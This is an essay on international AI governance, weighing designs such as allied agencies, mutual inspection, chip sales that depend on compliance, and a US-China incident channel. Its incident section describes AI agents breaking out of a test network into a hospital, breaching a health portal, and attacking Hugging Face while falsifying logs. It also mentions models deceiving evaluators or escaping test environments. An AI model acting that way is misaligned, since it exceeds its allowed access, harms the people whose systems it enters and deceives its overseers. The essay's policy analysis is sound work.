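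The UN Commission on Human Rights shows how much membership can damage an institution. States notorious for abusing human rights sat on it, and Libya chaired it in 2003. Libya's role was especially damaging because the commission was supposed to judge the kind of abuse Libya's government committed. Buchanan and Keohane say the commission's membership discredited it, and the UN replaced it in 2006.

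An AI regime could face the same problem if it set rules on surveillance. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries adopted. A Chinese vote on such standards could affect people far outside China, but Beijing would have much less opportunity to spread repression by voting on how to measure the size of a training run.

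This objection mostly concerns giving a state power over the rules, not binding it to them. Exempting China from a ban on AI-designed viruses would not protect Chinese citizens. Syria's membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention led to the removal of most of its declared chemicals without making its government respectable. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping an AI agreement narrow and barring states from voting on whether they themselves had broken the rules.

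An oversight regime couldn't remove vetoes entirely, because China is unlikely to accept obligations it has no power to shape. In an agreement with only two members, each government effectively has a veto anyway, since it can refuse to sign or leave later. A formal veto does more damage in a larger body that has to act against a violator, as when Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. It would also let one reluctant member weaken every new rule to the minimum it could accept.

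The regime's effects on human rights may matter more than who sits on its council. Suppose an agreement required governments to find scientists doing forbidden research. Chinese police could use this as an excuse to monitor and imprison people who had done nothing dangerous, and other governments could abuse it too. An institution that knowingly relied on such methods would break the rule of minimal moral acceptability, though having repressive states as members would not by itself do so. Inspections that mainly counted chips would create less of this danger than a programme for watching researchers.

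### Where a US-China deal leaves everyone else

The current US-China dialogue doesn't claim authority over other countries, so it hardly needs their consent. Their main complaint is that it doesn't help them. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) notes that Southeast Asia is about to use American and Chinese AI in finance, public administration and critical infrastructure, but has no part in the two countries' talks. If a Chinese company told Washington about a fault in a model used by Indonesian banks, the published terms wouldn't require either government to warn Jakarta.

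That would change if the United States and China started making rules for others. Under the proposed global halt, for example, they could punish countries that refused to join. On Buchanan and Keohane's standard, it would matter that only one of the two founders was a democracy. Other democracies would have to agree before the arrangement could easily claim a right to rule them.

Days before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union jointly called for control of frontier AI models. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), they wanted mandatory testing, outside review of companies' safety protocols, and serious incidents reported to other governments. They also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and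 the United Arab Emirates, but none from the United States or China.

The 20 countries' proposals are stricter than anything in the US-China dialogue, which is good evidence that including more states need not mean weaker rules. But limits are easier to propose for an industry that is mostly in other countries. Canada would give up much less under a cap on the largest training runs than the United States would, and the 20 countries can't make either leading power accept one.

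Third states have some influence as customers. The Tribune suggests that American and Chinese competition for markets could give India leverage. García Herrero reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different AI models, fell from around 70 per cent to nearly 30 per cent in a year. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but the drop shows that some users will switch. A group of countries could agree to buy only models that had passed outside tests, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to invite them to the talks.

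### Does wide membership produce thin rules?

China has designed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) for countries that feel left out of Western-led bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare the organization's proposed design with 14 other AI initiatives. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro.

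They score how strongly each initiative emphasises several principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculate its orientation:

Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also score how open membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They score formal structure separately, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows seven of the 15 initiatives.

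| Initiative | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
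| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it offer universal membership, apply no test of members' values, and strongly emphasize sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues also find that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies makes development a central goal, while six of the other seven do. This helps explain WAICO's appeal, since a government without reliable electricity or computing power may think that a body concerned only with frontier risks serves other countries' needs.

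The paper describes WAICO as accepting "normative thinness as the price of breadth", meaning that it can attract many members because it asks them to agree on little. This is the researchers' interpretation of WAICO's design. Their scores don't measure thinness directly, because the orientation formula subtracts one set of principles from another. A body that strongly supports all five principles scores +1, the same as one that supports only development, and a score near zero could mean strong but balanced commitments or almost none.

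Formal structure is the closest thing in the data to a measure of strength, though a body can have a budget and still have weak rules. The four universal initiatives average 2 points for formal structure and the other 11 average 2.9, but the two Chinese initiatives account for the whole difference. The other two universal initiatives, the UNESCO recommendation and the UN bodies, score 3 each, slightly above the average for narrower groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that universal membership must produce a weak institution.

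The researchers acknowledge other limits. They chose 15 prominent cases from more than a hundred, and they haven't tested whether other people would give the same scores. They also compare WAICO's founding statements with finished laws, which are naturally more detailed. The sample omits the UN's telecommunications agency, which works to close the digital divide, but Guey and colleagues argue that it would not share WAICO's position because it is a technical agency within the UN system.

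Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions for membership and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. Their paper appeared before WAICO's founding, which García Herrero dates to 29 July 2026, so the predictions can now be tested. Even if all three are right, WAICO's rules could still be strong or weak.

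### Two UN bodies with different claims to legitimacy

The UN created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of existing research, so its claim to legitimacy rests mainly on expertise. The dialogue gives every government an equal seat and also includes companies, researchers and civil society, so its claim rests mainly on participation.

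The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. But neither body can impose rules, so the panel threatens American sovereignty only if it is a step towards a body that can.

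Other governments set conditions for trusting the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that Britain asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because Russia had nominated an expert who, Ukraine said, had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. One expert among 40 has limited influence under majority rule, but could block findings if the panel needed unanimity.

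China asked the panel to make capacity building a core issue, a priority many governments share. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the dialogue's first session, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). An oversight regime that offered poorer countries only restrictions would probably struggle to win their support, even if the restrictions were sensible.

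The dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for cooperation, human rights and practical action, but no binding decision. An equal seat also doesn't guarantee equal influence. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. A small country may lack the diplomats to attend every meeting or the engineers to judge a technical proposal.

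The panel could help with that by giving every government the same scientific advice. In its preliminary report, published days before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to enter laboratories. If an American or Chinese company kept a dangerous result secret, the panel's 40 experts might know no more about it than the governments they advise.

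## What arrangements lie between full membership and exclusion?

China has an equal voice in the UN's AI dialogue, but neither of the UN's AI bodies can inspect a data centre. The founders of a regime with real powers would have to decide more carefully what a distrusted state could do in it. They might inspect Chinese data centres without sharing technology with China, for example, or sell China chips only while it kept to the rules. Governments have tried similar arrangements with uranium, chemicals and banking, and some have lasted for decades.

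### Allies first, rivals later

Allied governments can agree on rules among themselves, then offer their rivals membership or a separate deal. Belfield (2024) describes such a sequence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would first regulate its own AI companies. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that members met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large numbers of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most advanced models in a joint project.

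Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China because the United States and China are hostile to each other, China objects to the chip controls that would support the agency, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. He acknowledges that companies in a country outside the agency could undercut its safety standards.

China would be even less likely to join the joint project. Belfield argues that advanced AI has far more military uses than the International Space Station or the European physics laboratory CERN, where rivals have worked together, so letting an adversary help build it would create "an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". Even allies would have limited roles, because the United States would make the final decisions. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's contribution affects how much technology it receives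 and how soon it gets its aircraft.

Belfield would still let adversaries verify some of what the project was doing. He reasons that a state expecting to lose the race can accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten to escalate, perhaps with cyberattacks or military strikes. Evidence that the project was peaceful would make threats less likely. The allies would produce some of this evidence anyway, because they would have to tell one another when a training run started, how long it would last and how much computing power it needed. They could pass some of this information to China, which would then know roughly what the allies were building but not how to build it.

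How much this would reassure China depends on what its leaders fear. If they feared a secret American project, facts about the public project would help little unless their inspectors could look for others. If they feared falling behind, accurate facts could alarm them more, for example by showing that the allies had started a training run ten times larger than any in China.

The Secure Chips Agreement offers China more. The United States now denies China its best chips whatever China does about safety, but under the agreement China could buy them once it complied. Belfield argues that the threat of losing access would remain strong because chips go out of date quickly. If other countries doubled their computing power every year and a country without access added none, its computing power relative to theirs would fall to a quarter of its original level after two years. But China would have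 to meet standards written by its rivals and applied by an agency it didn't belong to.

China has accepted terms like that before, when it wanted access to foreign markets. It applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations, on terms stricter in some ways than those for existing members. Belfield's nuclear model was slow too, since the IAEA agreed on its standard inspection rules about 13 years after its founding in 1957. An eight-month American lead in AI could disappear long before a process that slow was finished.

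### Mutual inspection without shared technology

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s without sharing their enrichment technology. Under military rule, both had secretly worked on enriching uranium, and each suspected that the other might want a bomb. After civilian governments returned, their presidents began to show each other the plants. José Sarney of Brazil visited Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited Aramar in Brazil the following year.

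In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. The IAEA also takes part under an agreement signed that December. Its involvement gives other countries a reason to believe the results, since the two neighbours could otherwise cover for each other.

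Inspectors can check whether uranium is missing from an enrichment plant without seeing how its machines work. Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and in 2004 it settled a dispute with the IAEA by showing inspectors more of the pipes around them. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves. For example, 1,000 kilograms of uranium with 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235 contains 7 kilograms of that isotope. If the plant produces 100 kilograms of fuel at 4 per cent, 4 kilograms are in the fuel and 3 should be in the waste. If inspectors find only 1.8 kilograms in the waste, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing.

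AI inspectors could try to account for computing power in the same way, by estimating how much work a data centre's chips could have done and subtracting the work its owner declared. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, but companies typically get 30 to 50 per cent of this when they train a model. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips could therefore have done between 7.8 × 10^24 and 13 × 10^24 operations. This gap is about five times the largest training run that the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow. An owner could hide a forbidden run by claiming the chips had worked inefficiently, so inspectors would also need evidence from power sensors or records of network traffic.

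Mutual inspection was also easier for Argentina and Brazil because they had largely decided to stop competing. Neither had a bomb, and their nuclear programmes were of similar size. The United States and China are still competing, and the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. Chinese inspectors would therefore have far more to check than American inspectors, and the two governments might disagree about whether equal numbers of visits were fair.

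Argentina and Brazil have never accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol on undeclared sites. Their arrangement is therefore a better model for watching known data centres than for finding hidden ones.

### Benefits that depend on compliance

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention pressure other states to join by restricting trade with them. They may not supply non-members with the chemicals most useful for weapons. Since 2000 the ban has also covered chemicals with moderate civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Members can still sell common industrial chemicals such as phosgene to non-members, but the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals are for permitted purposes.

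These limits helped persuade the United States to join. By early 1997 the Senate had not approved the treaty, which was due to take effect on 29 April. American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 April. Security arguments also influenced the vote, but the threat to trade gave a powerful industry a reason to support inspections of its own factories.

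Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its limits on trade with non-members. Egypt and Israel both connect the issue to their wider security disputes, and losing access to a few chemicals matters little compared with a perceived military risk. China could reach a similar judgment about losing access to AI chips, particularly once it can make more of its own.

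Robert Trager and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones and could also deny them AI chips. Belfield prefers an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly, though he sees the difference as one of degree.

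Certification would expose few technical secrets, because the assessors would mostly examine laws and how well regulators enforced them. This focus is also its main weakness, because assessors could find the rules for companies well written and still miss a secret project started by the Chinese government itself. The import ban would also be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can test a chemical but can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified AI model to design a car.

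The record of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is evidence that certification can change a government's conduct. The FATF put the United Arab Emirates on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring in March 2022. The Emirates strengthened enforcement and left the list in February 2024. China and the United States both belong to the FATF, so rivals can join the same system. But the FATF suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, not because it had failed a review of its banking rules. China's government might fear losing an AI certificate in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, even if Chinese laboratories had followed every rule.

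The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales in the Gulf. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, which the department's announcement didn't describe in detail.

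At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. That is 1.4 per cent of the power planned for the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so Washington could make later batches depend on how G42 had handled earlier ones. But the known conditions are mainly meant to keep technology away from China, so G42 could meet them and still train a dangerous model. If Washington cut off G42 for breaking the rules, American companies would also lose sales, and the Trump administration could lose Gulf investment it wants.

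Chips with security features could make the conditions easier to enforce. Belfield describes chips that stop working unless another party regularly renews their permission, and chips that can't form the large clusters that frontier training needs. Another feature would test a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip were 5,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claimed, the round trip would take about 50 milliseconds longer than expected.

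Gulf states might accept such chips because they have few other suppliers. China probably wouldn't, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that the company's H20 chip could be tracked or disabled remotely. Conditional sales are therefore a better fit for countries that want to host data centres than for China.

### Cooperation on narrow technical questions

Washington and Beijing can most easily cooperate on technical matters that require neither side to give up much. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they would do "some joint guardrails". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for exchanging best practices rather than negotiating an arms-control deal. The exchanges would cover cyber threats, AI assistance with weapons,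 and unreliable AI, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

This approach would avoid the argument over chips that sidetracked the Geneva talks. But it would leave out most of what each government wants from the other, so either could withdraw without losing much.

China and the United States could begin by agreeing on definitions of AI terms. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records an exchange between CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them. They had held 14 rounds of talks on AI since 2019, according to a CISS essay collection from June 2026.

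A recent Chinese warning shows why this work is useful. On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* wrote that AI might threaten human survival in a *zhineng baofa*. English speakers would usually translate this as "intelligence explosion", meaning that AI rapidly improves itself, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". A promise to notify the other country of an intelligence explosion would be of little use if the two governments expected different events.

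The Indian Express reports that China's technical guidance, version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, already covers the danger of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments. Negotiators could use these descriptions to agree on warning signs. Wagman suggests signs such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in computing power. She wants governments to agree in advance which development steps these signs would slow or pause. That would go well beyond a glossary, because companies would have to stop work they wanted to continue.

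Chinese experts could also observe the International Network's work on testing without joining as full members. Before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three levels of membership. Core members would vote and have access to all shared resources. Associates could join working groups and use some of the resources, while observers would contribute expertise to particular projects. The paper suggests admitting Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations as associates or observers.

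The network could share its testing software and incident definitions with untrusted states fairly safely. Adan and colleagues expect institutes to be more reluctant to share details of a model's design or techniques for drawing out its abilities. They would limit some national security tests to countries that already share intelligence. Companies might also stop volunteering their models for testing if they thought the results would reach a rival.

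The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a reasonable first observer, since it has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be more awkward because it is, as Asia Society notes, on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Beijing might also object to having a lower status than Kenya or Singapore. Inviting individual scientists would partly avoid this problem, but they couldn't make promises for their government.

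American and Chinese engineers could also prepare verification methods before their governments agree on any limits. IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue for this and for writing joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI. It also wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium to coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. CAISI would lead competitions for verification technology, and philanthropists would fund the prizes.

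Joint measurement experiments have a good Cold War precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, partly because their governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. A 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons took effect in 1990, with new verification rules. American and Chinese teams could similarly run the same open-weight model on their own chips, measure it with the same power sensor, and compare the results.

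Such research could also become a substitute for an agreement. A government might fund sensors for years to show goodwill while refusing to let anyone install them. IFP also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, so Beijing could see the joint research as part of a plan to keep China behind.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September could be useful even if they agree on no limits on AI. IAPS suggests modelling it on the two countries' 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea. For AI, the two countries would define incidents, share routine information, set rules for notification and review each incident afterwards. IAPS argues that dialogues like this last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

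A channel can also fail when it is most needed. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. If an AI channel closed in the same way, the two governments couldn't use it when they were most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a useful model for deciding what to report. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report the time, place and nature of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The duty depends on the danger to other countries, so a state can report an accident without first accepting blame.

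### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network. Because of a configuration mistake, the agent can reach the internet, and it breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Australia has already reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster.

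The company would first have to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that the United States and China would both need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules may be too slow. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury, and even 24 hours would be too long if an agent were still active in a hospital.

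Next, an American official would contact a Chinese one. Asia Society warns that in both countries, the experts on AI models are often not the officials with authority. CAISI could explain what the agent had done, but it isn't a regulator. The Treasury leads the dialogue with only a small staff. CAISI could therefore prepare the notice with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and a duty officer could send it to CNCERT, China's national centre for computer emergencies. CnAISDA would be a poor first contact because it can't give a hospital instructions.

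If the hospital notices the intrusion first, CNCERT should be able to ask whether an American company recognises the activity and get an answer by a fixed deadline. The channel would be much less useful if it carried only voluntary admissions.

The threshold is harder to set. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent had only read the Chengdu hospital's appointment list, the incident would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

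These suggestions are compatible if technical staff hear about minor incidents and political leaders hear only about serious ones. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| What the agent did | Who in China should hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to enter the hospital's network and failed | CNCERT, in a regular summary | Every three months |
| Entered but changed nothing, and has stopped | CNCERT | 24 hours |
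| Interrupted care, or is still out of control | CNCERT and senior officials | 1 hour |
| Reached nuclear command or similarly critical systems | The president, through the leaders' channel | Immediately |

The governments should count incidents rather than agents. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a separate notice for each would have made the attack harder to understand.

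The American notice should give the time the agent entered, the machines it reached, the changes it made and whether it has stopped. It should also list the internet addresses the agent used, so that the hospital can block them and search its own records for them. Because the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, the company should keep its records where its agents can't alter them and send CNCERT a cryptographic commitment to those records. If the two governments later reviewed the incident, China could use the commitment to check that nobody had changed the records since it was sent.

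The company could withhold the model's parameters, design and training methods, and China could withhold patients' records and the layout of the hospital's network. It is harder to decide what to disclose about the weakness the agent exploited. The hospital needs enough information to close it, but American hospitals might have the same weakness, and working attack code would help Chinese hackers exploit it there. The notice should therefore identify the affected software and a way to protect it, but leave out the code. Skilled hackers might still work out the attack from the notice, so the American government would have to warn its own hospitals at the same time.

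The United States would also need a reason to report an embarrassing mistake. Suppose it would lose 10 points by admitting the mistake, or 40 if it stayed silent and China later traced the intrusion. Reporting is then better if the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent. The channel would therefore work best for incidents that the other country would probably discover anyway. Early notice would still help, because the hospital could respond sooner and Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect an attack.

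A notice can't prove that the intrusion was an accident. A government could attack a hospital deliberately and then report it as a mistake, so notification should not protect it from investigation or a claim for damages. Neither Washington nor Beijing would report its own spying through the channel, so the lack of a notice would not rule out the involvement of an American or Chinese agent.

Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information. If American officials used a Chinese company's report to justify new sanctions, for example, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to hide the next incident. McGuire doubts that the two countries can agree on much, but also thinks dialogue could help them understand the risks and build confidence.

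### The four designs compared

Governments could combine these designs. For example, American and Chinese engineers could test sensors together now, inspectors could later use them in both countries, and Washington could license more chip exports to China as the inspections succeeded. The table gives a separate assessment of each design, with China as the distrusted state.

| Design | Legitimacy | Leverage over China | China's access to dangerous capabilities |
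|---|---|---|---|
| Allies first, rivals later | Strong among allies; weak in China while others write the rules | Moderate if China wants chips or membership; weaker as it makes its own chips | Low, because China stays out of joint development |
| Mutual inspection | Strong between the two countries; others may want an outside inspector | Moderate, because cheating could end China's right to inspect | Low if inspectors see only totals and sensor results; higher if they see models or code |
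| Benefits that depend on compliance | Good if every country faces the same test; poor if politics decides who passes | Potentially the strongest, but only while China needs the benefit | Highest, because chips directly increase what China can build |
| Narrow technical cooperation | Easy for both governments to accept; offers other countries little | Weak, because China loses little by leaving | Low if partners withhold attack code and ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
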